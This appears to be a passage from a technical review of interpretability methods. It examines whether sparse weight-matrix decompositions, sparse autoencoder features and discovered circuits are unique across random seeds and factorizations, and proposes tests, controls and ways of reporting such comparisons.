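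The objection is right that uniqueness has a limit. If the network needs a block of units on every input, sparsity over inputs determines only the sum of those units. Any invertible matrix can still mix the units within the block, as it could before we required sparsity. An analyst can therefore make claims about the block but not about its individual units.

### Agreement between seeds in a language model

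Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD decompositions of their language model from different seeds. For each unit in one run, they took its highest cosine similarity with any unit in the other run, then averaged these values. As a baseline, they computed the same score for units at their random starting values. The next section covers the score's pitfalls.

| Compared part | After training | At the random start |
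|---|---|---|
| Read vectors | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Write vectors | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Rank-one matrices aᵢbᵢ | 0.28 | 0.01 |

All three scores are far above their baselines, so the runs find something in common. But a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and the score for whole units is only 0.28. The cosine between two rank-one matrices is the cosine between their read vectors times the cosine between their write vectors, so if both are 0.5, the product is 0.25. The score for whole units is the most relevant of the three because a unit is defined by its rank-one matrix.

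Some of the disagreement could arise because directions within a block are arbitrary, so two runs might find the same block but divide it into different units. Bushnaq and colleagues also grouped units that tend to act together into larger components, which should increase agreement if this were the main cause. The score for these components was 0.32, hardly higher than for single units, but they did not tune the grouping carefully, so it may not have found the right blocks.

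Agreement between seeds also depends on the training objective. Transcoders trained to reproduce each layer's output scored 0.81, but when Bushnaq and colleagues trained them to preserve only the network's final output, the score fell to 0.44. VPD is also trained mainly on the final output. Many different changes inside a network can lead to nearly the same predictions, so this objective may constrain the units less than one that fixes every layer's output. The higher agreement doesn't show that the transcoder features are closer to the network's own mechanisms, because a transcoder replaces the layer with a different kind of function.

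Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that there may be no single correct decomposition. Just as many settings of a network's weights work equally well, many optimal decompositions could all be faithful to its computation. The seed comparison is compatible with this, but also with incomplete training. The runs might have stopped at different imperfect solutions, and the adversarial test shows that the decomposition could be improved. To distinguish the two explanations, one would need to know whether both runs reached equally good values of the objective, and whether further training brings their units closer together.

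Another experiment tested whether units split when VPD has more of them available. It counted two units as a match if the cosine between their write vectors was above 0.5. In a small decomposition, 2.7% of the units had more than one match in a decomposition with eight times the capacity, compared with 57% for transcoders whose capacity also grew eightfold. But even two VPD runs of the same size have an average best cosine of only 0.48, so many units may have had no match at all, which makes the 2.7% figure weaker evidence against splitting.

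### Directions that the data never visits

Activations can't determine how a unit responds to inputs that never occur. Suppose hv = 0 for a direction v and every input h in the data. Replacing the read vector aᵢ with aᵢ + v then leaves unit i's activations unchanged. The sum of the units changes by vbᵢ, but adding a unit with read vector −v and write vector bᵢ cancels this change. The added unit is never active on the data, so it doesn't increase a penalty on units per input. SWD's calibration weighting has the same limitation, because errors along v don't affect its objective.

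This matters most when an analyst studies a few prompts rather than the full range of text. For example, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) ran SPD on the toy model with five inputs, using only the second input. The unit it found had the correct weights for that input and arbitrary weights for the other four. Removing such a unit could disrupt the network whenever one of the other inputs appears.

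Their solution, targeted parameter decomposition, trains on both the chosen inputs and general text. Each weight matrix W has a catch-all piece equal to W minus the sum of its units. An adversary can remove this piece on the chosen inputs, so a few units have to produce the correct output without it. On general text, the piece always stays. Both sets of data contribute to the penalty on importance, so mechanisms used only on general text move into the catch-all piece, and the remaining units interfere with general text as little as possible.

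Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the weights of a 12-layer language model for two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". Removing the units specific to one prompt stopped the model from completing it, while the KL divergence on most other text stayed below 0.01. When they used only the two prompts for the decomposition, the units still reproduced the right completions, but removing them badly disrupted the model's output on other text. Success on the chosen inputs is therefore weak evidence about a unit's weights in other directions.

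They also ran the two-prompt decomposition with two seeds on the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues had used. The units agreed much more closely across seeds than in the full decomposition, especially in their read vectors. The write vectors in the query and key matrices of attention were less consistent. The model compares the vectors produced by the query matrix with those produced by the key matrix, so a decomposition may be able to rotate both sets together without changing the comparison much.

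In another check, Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the weights for each prompt separately. The joint decomposition had 77 units, and 69 of them closely matched a unit from at least one separate run. Of these 69, 18 matched only the numpy run, 19 only the pandas run, and 32 appeared to serve both prompts. The other eight of the 77 had no strong match.

The task was much easier than decomposing the whole model. The two prompts have three tokens each and share the first, so each matrix receives at most five different activation vectors. The 77 units average about three per matrix. The full decomposition uses 1,708 units for the same two prompts, so the targeted units must combine many of the finer ones. Vigouroux and Sharkey explain that this happens when units always act together in fixed proportions on the chosen inputs. The good agreement between seeds therefore applies to coarse units that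 describe two prompts, and adding prompts could split them.

Redundant mechanisms create another ambiguity. If either of two attention layers can copy a token alone, the penalty on importance favours keeping one and ignoring the other, but either could be the one kept. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a small network to have two such layers, and their decomposition missed many of the redundant units. They also found preliminary signs of the same problem when they targeted a decomposition of the four-layer model at code in the style-sheet language CSS. A full decomposition still has units for the ignored mechanism, although their importance may be zero, whereas a targeted one can leave that mechanism in the catch-all piece. A run with another seed might keep it and drop its counterpart.

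### When a trained representation inherits the spark condition

All these methods look for units that are needed for few inputs, but none comes with a proof that training produces activations from which sparse features can be recovered. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) proves such a result for a network that learns to predict labels.

The theorem assumes that each input comes from a list c of n hidden variables, of which at most k are nonzero. The input determines c, but the label probabilities depend only on a shorter vector cD*, where D* has one row, or atom, for each hidden variable. The log ratio of any two label probabilities is a linear function of cD*. The theorem also assumes that the spark of D* is greater than 2k, so cD* determines c. Under these assumptions, the trained representation contains a part cD, where D has the same spark as D*.

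The proof has three steps:

1. At the lowest possible loss, the network's label probabilities equal the true ones. The log ratios are therefore equal too, and they are linear in c. It follows that the part of the representation that affects the predicted label is also linear in c, so we can write it as cD.
2. If cD = 0 for some list c, all the log ratios are zero. Since the labels depend on every direction of cD*, it follows that cD* = 0.
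3. D and D* have the same rank, so the converse also holds. The same combinations of rows therefore add up to zero in both matrices, and their sparks are equal.

The theorem guarantees that sparse codes are unique once we know D, but not that we can find D from the activations. Finding D also requires enough samples with varied codes.

Having the trained D improved recovery in Zhou and Klindt's experiment, which used 16 hidden variables, an 8-dimensional representation and 64 labels. An ℓ1 method given D recovered the hidden variables almost perfectly from codes with one, two or three nonzero entries. When a dictionary learning method had to find the atoms too, the average correlation with the true variables was about 0.86 for 1-sparse codes and fell clearly as more variables became active. The atoms are unique for 1-sparse codes if there are enough samples and no two atoms are parallel,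 so the imperfect score is probably due to the solver or its penalty.

The assumptions are strong. Training must reach the global optimum, the label probabilities must have exactly the assumed form, and every input must be exactly k-sparse. The representation also needs at least cD* dimensions. If it has fewer, Zhou and Klindt prove that the best representation is generally not linear in the hidden variables. This may well apply to language models, which have to choose among tens of thousands of tokens using a representation with far fewer dimensions. Zhou and Klindt consider the assumption that a true sparse process underlies the data to be the largest gap between their theory and real networks.

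The theorem also concerns activations, not the factors of a weight matrix. A unit's activation is a linear function of the network's activations. If h = cD, the unit's activation is haᵢ = cDaᵢ, and it responds to one hidden variable alone only if Daᵢ has a single nonzero entry. Every variable can have such a unit only if D has rank n, which is impossible when there are more variables than dimensions. In the experiment, the best linear readout explained only about half of the variance of the 16 variables, while the ℓ1 method recovered nearly all of it. So even when the hidden variables are uniquely recoverable, factoring the next weight matrix can't give each of them a unit that responds to it alone.

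## Repeating the factorization and comparing the units

Where no theorem applies, an analyst can fit the same matrix from several starting points and check whether each run recovers the same units. If two runs fit equally well but produce different units, that is direct evidence that the matrix and the budget do not determine the units. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that the units are unique, because every run may have missed the same alternative.

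As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a comparison for sparse factors of a trained weight matrix. Yan and colleagues repeated only one factorization with different seeds, the control with a random orthogonal B, whose units differ between seeds by construction. None of the configurations for the paper's experiments in their code repository, *Sparse Weight Decomposition*, compares SWD's factors across starts. Most of the evidence concerns sparse autoencoders, which factor a network's activations instead of its weights.

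The test has five steps:

1. Fit W from about ten different starts, with the same number of units, budget and calibration text.
2. Keep the runs whose error is within a small margin of the lowest, and choose the margin beforehand.
3. For each pair of runs, compute the cosine between every rank-one matrix aᵢbᵢ in one run and every rank-one matrix in the other.
4. Match the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
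5. Report the whole distribution of matched similarities and, for each unit, how often it returns.

The second step excludes runs that got stuck in a worse local minimum.

### Starting points that really differ

SWD always starts from the identity, so the analyst has to vary the starting point. Shuffling the rows of the identity would only return the same units in a different order, because the solver treats all units alike. A better choice is to start B at a random sparse matrix that is far from singular, and A at a pruned copy of WB⁻¹. These runs may need more than SWD's usual 40 rounds to reach the same error. If they never reach it, the solver is getting stuck and the comparison can't show whether the units are unique.

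Runs that start from the same atoms can agree for reasons unrelated to the data. Fel and colleagues (2025) proposed archetypal autoencoders as a more stable kind of sparse autoencoder, in which each atom is a weighted average of reference points found by clustering the activations. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out that every run begins with the same atoms, so the distance between runs is zero before training starts. When they gave an ordinary autoencoder the same start on the language model Pythia-160M, its runs ended closer together than the archetypal ones, at an average cosine distance (one minus the cosine) of 0.11 compared with 0.17. With random starts, the distance between archetypal runs fell from 0.88 to 0.35 during training, while ordinary autoencoders reached 0.17. So the archetypal constraint seems to have slowed convergence, and the reported stability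 came from the shared start.

Brzozowski and Chung recommend plotting the distance between runs throughout training. Runs that begin far apart and move closer together are evidence that the data constrain the answer. For SWD, we can compute the distance after each round.

The same problem can affect published collections. Paulo and Belrose (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that Google DeepMind told them all the autoencoders in its Gemma Scope collection had the same initial seed. Paulo and Belrose think this probably explains why other researchers could match features so well between adjacent layers.

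We can also quickly check whether a single SWD fit depends on its initialization. For the output projection, unit i begins by writing only to output i, so we can count how many units still write most strongly to their original output after fitting. If the final units were unrelated to the initialization, we would expect about one in 768 to do so. A high count would mean that the initialization largely determined the write vectors.

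Runs that differ only in their starts still use the same data. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, gave every run the same text in the same order and suspect that this made their features easier to match. A second set of SWD runs should therefore use different calibration text as well as different starts.

### Scoring whole units

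The cosine between two units' rank-one matrices is the product of their read and write cosines, and it doesn't depend on how either unit is scaled. We should keep its sign, because a unit with the same read vector and the opposite write vector has the opposite effect, but would count as a match if we took the absolute value of each cosine. We should also compare the units' sizes, ‖aᵢ‖‖bᵢ‖, which the cosine doesn't measure. Otherwise, if another run split a unit into two identical halves, the unit would seem to match either half perfectly.

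Comparing only one side can hide a difference. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) has the factorizations W·I and I·W, which have no unit in common. Their best matching gives these scores:

| Matched units | Read cosine | Write cosine | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 of each | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Unit 2 of each | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 |

Each side contains a perfect match, and every score is above 0.7, the threshold used in several autoencoder studies. Cosines this high are common by chance in two dimensions but not in 768. Mixing can still produce them in any number of dimensions. If we add t times a perpendicular vector of equal length to a read vector, its cosine with the original is 1/√(1 + t²), which is 0.71 for t = 1, 0.89 for t = 0.5 and 0.995 for t = 0.1. A threshold of 0.7 therefore accepts a unit that is an equal mixture of two others. Reporting the share of units above 0.7,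 0.9 and 0.99 would be better.

The Hungarian algorithm efficiently finds the best one-to-one matching. Many studies instead report the mean max cosine similarity, which averages each unit's similarity to its best match and lets several units match the same one. If one run has ten near copies of a unit that appears once in the other run, all ten count as found. This average is never lower than the one-to-one average, so the 0.28 score for whole units in the seed comparison of parameter components is an upper limit on their one-to-one agreement. The choice has made little difference for autoencoders, where Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the two rules gave sets of matched features with an overlap of 98%. Nobody has checked this for sparse weight factors.

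A component that all the vectors share can inflate every cosine. Brzozowski and Chung clustered the activations of Pythia-160M and found an average cosine of 0.36 between the cluster centres, which fell to 0.002 when they first subtracted the mean activation. A similar problem can affect write vectors, because adding a constant to all of a vector's entries has no effect after the next LayerNorm. We should subtract the mean of each write vector's entries before comparing it with others.

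Read vectors can also differ in directions that the inputs hardly use. To allow for this, we can compare the activations of matched units on the same held-out text. Lim and colleagues did this for autoencoder features matched by decoder vector. The median correlation was 0.90 for matched features and at most 0.03 for the second-best match, so their matches appear to be real.

Yan and colleagues computed similar scores between different units within one fit of the GPT-2 output projection, which helps in interpreting similarities between runs. For 95% of pairs, the correlation between the two units' full contributions to the output was below 0.005 in absolute value. For units 373 and 481, it was 0.345. Their read patterns are opposed and so are their write directions, so the minus signs cancel and the correlation is positive. A similarity of 0.3 between runs would be far above the level for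 most pairs of different units, but it could still come from two different units.

### Reporting more than an average

An average cosine similarity of 0.5 could mean that half the units reappear exactly in the other run and the rest are unrelated to anything in it, or that every unit is 60 degrees away from its counterpart. An analyst could rely on some of the units only in the first case. Paulo and Belrose found a distribution with two peaks, one for features with a close counterpart and one for "orphans" without one.

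A claim about one unit should rest on how often that unit returns across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations and estimated this rate for each feature. Most features returned in nearly every run or in almost none, with few in between. A rough estimate needs far fewer runs. If a unit returns in all of ten other runs, its true rate of return is probably at least 74%, at 95% confidence. If it returns in all of 95 other runs, this lower bound rises to 97%.

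Units also differ in how much they matter. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features that almost always reappeared across runs, and separately removed four times as many that almost never did. Removing the unstable features had much less effect on both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. An analyst factoring weights should therefore report both the share of units that reappear and the share of the layer's output that comes from them.

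### Units that return only as a group

Two runs can find the same group of units but mix them differently. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with synthetic data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in general directions, while the other 20 lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. They also found the plane but divided it differently each time, so features in it had only about a 25% chance of reappearing with another seed.

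Something similar may happen in GPT-2. The unstable features of one run lay in nearly the same subspace as those of another, and this subspace was smaller than that of the stable features. Its effective dimension, a measure of how many directions the features use, was still 59% to 65% of the full space. Two random subspaces of that size would already overlap by about 60%, so a shared subspace leaves much undetermined. Gerasimov and colleagues say that this mechanism may not explain every unstable feature.

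For weights, part of the agreement between groups is automatic because both sets of units add up to nearly the same matrix. If most units match exactly, the sums of the remaining ones must nearly match too. We learn more from small groups. If units 12 and 40 in one run have the same sum as units 7 and 300 in another, and none of these units has a match of its own, the matrix determines the pair's sum but not how that sum splits into units.

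### Three controls

A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing the scores for a matrix with a known answer, a matrix without structure, and unrelated units.

The first control is a planted matrix. We keep the supports of the fitted A and B, draw new values for the nonzero entries, and multiply the factors. We then add noise until the error of the planted factors on this matrix equals the error of SWD's factors on W. The shuffled entries of W − AB can serve as the noise. The solver should recover the planted units from the same kinds of starts as before. If it finds different units with a lower error than the planted ones, the noise is too large for even the best factorization to reveal the planted units.

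Passing this control doesn't guarantee success on a trained network. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) generated synthetic data from 4,096 known atoms and compared the dictionaries learned from different seeds. For ordinary TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k largest activations, the average cosine similarity between matched atoms was 0.606. Allowing negative activations, penalizing similar atoms that are active together, and using a more powerful encoder raised it to 0.999. On activations from Pythia-160M, the same changes gave 0.797, slightly below the ordinary autoencoder's 0.813.

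For the second control, we shuffle the entries within each row of W, which keeps the length of every row, and repeat the fits. If the units agree as closely as before, the agreement doesn't depend on anything that training put into W. The SVD, for example, gives reproducible units for almost any matrix. Gerasimov and colleagues ran a comparable control by training autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, but automatic explanations of the features could still score highly, so a convincing description of a unit can't replace this control.

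The third control gives a chance baseline. Among 768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one closest to a given vector has an absolute cosine of about 0.12 with it. For their own baseline, Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one of their dictionaries, which preserves the cosines within it but destroys any correspondence with the other. No pair then reached a cosine of 0.7. A rotation would fill in the zeros of sparse units, so we can instead randomly reorder the input coordinates and the output coordinates of one run, applying the same two reorderings to all its units. Some neurons probably connect to far more units than others, so it is safer to swap only coordinates with similar numbers of connections.

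Together, the first two controls help to interpret the result for W:

| Trained matrix | Planted matrix | Shuffled matrix | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs agree | Planted units return | Runs disagree | The units are reproducible because of structure in W |
| Runs agree | Planted units don't return | Runs disagree | The solver is consistent, but may be finding the wrong units |
| Runs agree | Either result | Runs agree | The solver or its starts may be producing the agreement |
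| Runs disagree | Planted units return | Either result | The budget probably doesn't determine the units of W |
| Runs disagree | Planted units don't return | Either result | The solver is too weak for this test |

Even the best outcome, in the top row, shows only that the procedure is reproducible, not that the network uses these units. An analyst who rotated the residual stream before fitting might find a different set of units that repeated fits recover just as reliably.

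### Trained networks with known units

Planted matrices are artificial, so some researchers train networks whose units they know in advance. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at once. The MLP's output is then a sum of eight known vectors. The neurons are also much easier to interpret than those of an ordinary model with the same loss.

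They then tested whether two methods could recover the neurons of one layer, giving each method the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. The average cosine between a neuron's true output vector and the closest learned one was 0.71 for a transcoder and 0.47 for a sparse autoencoder, compared with about 0.24 by chance. These scores use the best match for each neuron and compare only output vectors, so they may overstate how many whole neurons the methods recovered. Even under these favourable conditions, a reproducible feature could be some distance from the true one.

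This model tests methods that work on activations, but a test of weight factorization needs a matrix that is a product of two sparse factors. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained so that most of their weights are zero, which perform simple tasks with smaller circuits than dense models of similar loss. In each attention head, no nonlinear function acts on the head's coordinates between the value matrix and the output matrix. In a weight-sparse model, the product of these matrices should therefore be a trained example of W = AB with both factors sparse. An analyst could give the solver only this product and check whether it recovers the head's coordinates as units. This would be easier than SWD's usual task because an attention head has far fewer coordinates than the residual stream, but a failure would still be informative.

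### Seed studies of sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder's encoder vector corresponds roughly to a read vector, and its decoder vector to a write vector. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared only if matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave it the same one-to-one counterpart, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each case. Most other studies compare only decoders. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* accepts only unique matches. *PhysSAE* studies networks trained to solve physical equations.

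*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) studies language models such as Gemma 3 and Llama before and after pruning, using dictionaries eight times as wide as the model. *PhysSAE* (2026) compares three autoencoders for each network and reports an average over all one-to-one matches.

| Study | Model and number of features | Matching rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 | One-to-one, encoder and decoder | 42% shared by two seeds |
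| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 | One-to-one, encoder and decoder | 30% shared by two seeds |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | Best match, decoder | 52% return in at least 95% of runs, 10% in at most 5% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 8,192 | Best match, decoder | 64% return in both other runs |
| *How Pruning Reshapes Features* | Several language models | Unique match | 1.1% to 3.9% shared by two seeds |
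| *PhysSAE* | Physics networks | One-to-one, decoder | Average cosine of about 0.35 |

The percentages all use a threshold of 0.7 but range from about 1% to 64%. The matching rule alone probably doesn't explain the range, since one-to-one and best-match rules gave similar results where researchers compared them. The studies also differ in their models, dictionary sizes and training.

Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and when more features were active at once, and more overlap after longer training. In GPT-2 experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, however, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion training tokens.

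Stability also depends on the sparsity rule. With an ℓ1 penalty, 81% of the GPT-2 features were stable and almost none were unstable, but the autoencoder fit the activations less well, explaining 83% of their variance compared with 89% for TopK. The stability advantage of ℓ1 may not be general, since Brzozowski and Chung note that another group found TopK more consistent.

It is hard to predict from this how many SWD units would reappear if the factorization were repeated. SWD limits the number of nonzero entries, as TopK does, and its codes are much denser than those of the GPT-2 autoencoders, which both suggest low stability. An average SWD code at 75% sparsity uses 144 of 768 units, while the autoencoders used 64 of 16,384 features. But SWD normally has no more units than output dimensions, and its write vectors must also be sparse, which should both improve stability.

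### Attempts to improve or predict stability

Nelson and colleagues, in their work on identifiable autoencoders, prove that two encoders can share a dictionary, reconstruct the data equally well and still activate different features. With ordinary TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M, the matched dictionary atoms had an average cosine of 0.81, but the sets of features active on the same input overlapped by only 40%. Allowing negative activations raised these figures to 0.87 and 63%. SWD already allows negative values, so it can't gain from this change, but it can have the same underlying problem. If B is close to singular, two fits can have nearly the same write vectors and very different read vectors, which is another reason to score the read and write vectors together.

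Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, improved agreement between seeds by requiring the encoder and decoder vectors of each feature to have an inner product of one. This removes some of the freedom to change one vector without the other. The method doesn't apply to the GPT-2 output projection, where read and write vectors have different numbers of entries and therefore no inner product.

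Stability may also be predictable without repeated runs. Lim and colleagues trained a classifier on six statistics from a single autoencoder, such as how often a feature is active and how large its activations are. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the classifier ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency alone. The best single predictor was crowding, the average cosine between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features in crowded regions were more stable, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

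The same may not hold for weights, because nearly parallel write vectors can make the units of an inexact fit less stable. The classifier also needed recalibration between language models. It ranked only 41% of pairs correctly, which is worse than chance, when it was trained on Pythia-70M and applied to GPT-2 with the original scaling. Rescaling the statistics for GPT-2 raised this to 77%. A predictor for weight factors would first need stability labels from repeated factorizations.

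## What a circuit claim can say when the units are not unique

When a layer has more than one factorization, the same behaviour can have more than one correct circuit. The earlier example W = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] maps (h₁, h₂) to (h₁, h₁ + h₂). Suppose the behaviour is the value of output 2. In W·I, unit 2 adds the inputs and writes the sum to output 2, so the circuit is one unit with three connections. In I·W, unit 1 carries h₁ to both outputs and unit 2 carries h₂ to output 2, so the circuit needs both units and all five connections.

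Both circuits get perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity. If we leave either circuit intact and hold every other unit at its average, output 2 stays exactly the same. If we hold the circuit's units at their averages instead, output 2 no longer responds to the input. The scores therefore give no reason to prefer either set of units.

The two accounts disagree about what happens when we remove a unit. Each factorization has one unit that reads only input 1. Removing it from W·I leaves output 2 unchanged, but removing it from I·W turns h₁ + h₂ into h₂. If we allow a sixth nonzero entry, the effect can even change sign:

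W = [[1, 2], [0, 1]] · [[1, −1], [0, 1]].

Here the unit that reads only input 1 contributes −h₁ to output 2, and the other unit offsets this by contributing 2h₁ + h₂. Depending on the factorization, an analyst could say that the unit reading input 1 promotes output 2, suppresses it or has no effect on it.

Similarly, the random dense factorizations that Yan and colleagues used as a control in GPT-2 also gave circuits with high sufficiency and necessity, although their units were arbitrary.

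### Claims that survive a change of factorization

We can sort claims about the 2-by-2 layer by checking them in both of its sparsest factorizations.

| Claim | In W·I | In I·W |
|---|---|---|
| Output 2 is h₁ + h₂ | True | True |
| Setting input 1 to zero lowers output 2 by h₁ | True | True |
| Subtracting [[1, 1], [0, 0]] from W lowers output 2 by h₁ | True | True |
| One unit is enough to produce output 2 | True | False |
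| Some unit adds the two inputs | True | False |
| No unit writes to both outputs | True | False |

The choice of units doesn't affect the first three claims, which concern the whole matrix or a stated change to it, but the other three are about the units themselves.

Many claims about units can be restated as claims about W. Setting unit i to zero is the same as subtracting the matrix aᵢbᵢ from W. If an analyst publishes that matrix, anyone can subtract it and measure the same effect, whichever factorization they use. If the analyst instead holds the unit at an average value μᵢ, the layer also gains a constant output μᵢbᵢ, so the report should give μᵢ or the text used to compute it.

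The measured effect of the unit 205 edit is a claim of this kind, because Yan and colleagues applied the edit to GPT-2's original matrix. On the prompt "The opposite of up is", their strongest edit raised the score of "down" relative to "left" by 0.216, while the average KL divergence on seven unrelated prompts was only about 0.00004. These measurements would be the same even if no other factorization contained unit 205. But the edit combined the unit's read vector with an output direction chosen to favour "down" over "left", so it did not test the unit's own write vector.

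The circuit scores are further from the original network. Yan and colleagues measure sufficiency relative to the model that uses AB with no units removed. They point out that a small average error does not guarantee that this model agrees with the original on every input. Subtracting the selected units' contributions from hW instead of hAB would test necessity in the original network.

When the units are not unique, the size of a known circuit is still an upper limit on the size needed. One unit with three connections can produce output 2, even after someone finds the factorization I·W. Neither that circuit nor the one with two units and five connections is necessary for output 2. A lower limit has to hold for every allowed factorization. For example, any exact factorization needs at least as many units as the rank of W.

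Claims that no unit does something are the hardest to support. Suppose W is square and invertible, and choose any read vector a and write vector b. Then

det(W − ab) = det(W) · (1 − bW⁻¹a).

Unless bW⁻¹a is zero, we can rescale b so that bW⁻¹a equals one. W − ab then has determinant zero and rank one less than W, so one fewer unit is enough to produce it. Adding the chosen unit gives an exact factorization of W with the usual number of units. Without sparsity, an analyst can therefore make a unit from almost any pair of input and output patterns, so whether a given unit exists depends on which factorizations we allow.

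It is safer to remove the direction corresponding to some piece of information from the layer's input and report whether the behaviour changes than to claim that no unit carries that information. The result still covers only the inputs tested. Yan and colleagues warn that their own scores do not guarantee coverage of rare cases that matter for safety.

### Competing circuits when the units are fixed

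Unique units do not guarantee a unique circuit. Méloux and colleagues studied networks in which the units are ordinary neurons, so there is nothing to factor. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible part of this network by itself and found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer.

They then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. Circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. They also worked in reverse, starting from two logical formulas for XOR and looking for neurons that behave like a formula's intermediate steps when an experimenter changes their values. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each formula.

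When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. These are undercounts, because the researchers skipped the largest circuits. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, but the effect levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

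Choosing the sparsest circuit did not solve the problem of non-uniqueness in these experiments. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* followed up with more small networks trained on logical tasks. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly correlated with uniqueness. Larger hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models might behave differently, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should explain why. There is now some evidence that it doesn't. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in GPT-2 that choose which of two names is the indirect object of a sentence. After finding one, they searched for another while penalizing reuse of the first circuit's connections. The two circuits have 1,158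 and 1,289 connections between attention heads and MLPs but share only 96. Each picks the correct name every time with all other connections set to zero.

A large drop in accuracy after removing a circuit does not show that the circuit is the only one that can do the task. Accuracy fell to about 46%, close to chance, when the researchers removed either of the two circuits and kept the rest of the network. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's connections in place but takes out the 96 that the two share. Those shared connections may be important, or the remaining parts of the network may interfere with the second circuit.

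Chen and colleagues conclude that a discovered circuit is one of many valid ways to perform the task. But they set the unused connections to zero, which puts GPT-2 in a state it never enters in normal use, and some of their circuits may work only in that state. Their result still shows that the usual tests can accept two almost entirely different circuits.

### Comparing two circuits

Non-uniqueness causes the most trouble when researchers compare circuits, for example to ask whether two models perform a task in the same way. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) shows how much the answer can depend on the method. Sheng and Fu trained transformers to predict the next step of simple logical proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, then compared a dense model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero.

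For each model, Sheng and Fu listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in the circuit. They scored overlap as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. The average was 0.666, about the score of two lists that share eight heads. But many heads had tied scores, and the program broke ties in order of head number. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random instead, without changing the circuits or scores, the overlap fell to 0.028, so most of the apparent similarity came from the numbering.

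Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave an overlap of 0.163, barely above the 0.155 expected by chance. In a separate analysis of individual weights, where the top ten heads had no ties, the overlap between heads was also close to chance.

Other results were more stable. Sheng and Fu compared models that had started reinforcement learning from three checkpoints and ranked them by the share of components in their circuits. The ranking was the same when they extracted their smallest kind of circuit again. For two larger kinds, it was the same whether they treated the query and key parts of attention as one component or two. They note that a reproducible ranking by size does not show that the extractions found the same components.

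An experiment can also show that two different circuits do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models for a copying task. The model receives a sequence such as A B C D, later receives A B C again, and has to predict D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, which could suggest that the model uses separate mechanisms for them.

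Further tests did not support that conclusion. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most conditions achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect separate mechanisms in small transformers that the researchers had trained to use separate components for two rules.

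*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) argues that the opposite mistake is also possible, because a model may use several mechanisms for what looks like one task, and averaging over all the examples can merge them into a single circuit. It proposes grouping the examples first and finding a circuit for each group. In one comparison, neither group's circuit worked on the other's version of the task.

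An analyst with two different weight circuits should test each on the other's inputs. If both circuits work on both sets of inputs, the difference between their units is not evidence that the model uses two mechanisms. If each works only on its own inputs, the model may well be using different mechanisms, even if the circuits share many units.

### Useful circuits and coexisting accounts

Yan and colleagues describe their circuits as "local and non-unique". In their view, each circuit explains one task under one set of choices and is not a complete account of how the model works. They also warn that their method of ranking units can miss important connections, and that the results may depend on how units are removed. They tested one alternative, setting units to zero instead of to their averages, and SWD still needed fewer connections than the other methods on all four GPT-2 tasks.

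A circuit can be useful without being unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic standard, under which an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the network. W·I and I·W both meet this standard, because each predicts the output for every input and the effect of every change to W. An analyst who wants to compress a layer or find a useful edit has to test the compressed layer or the edit, but doesn't have to show that the units are unique.

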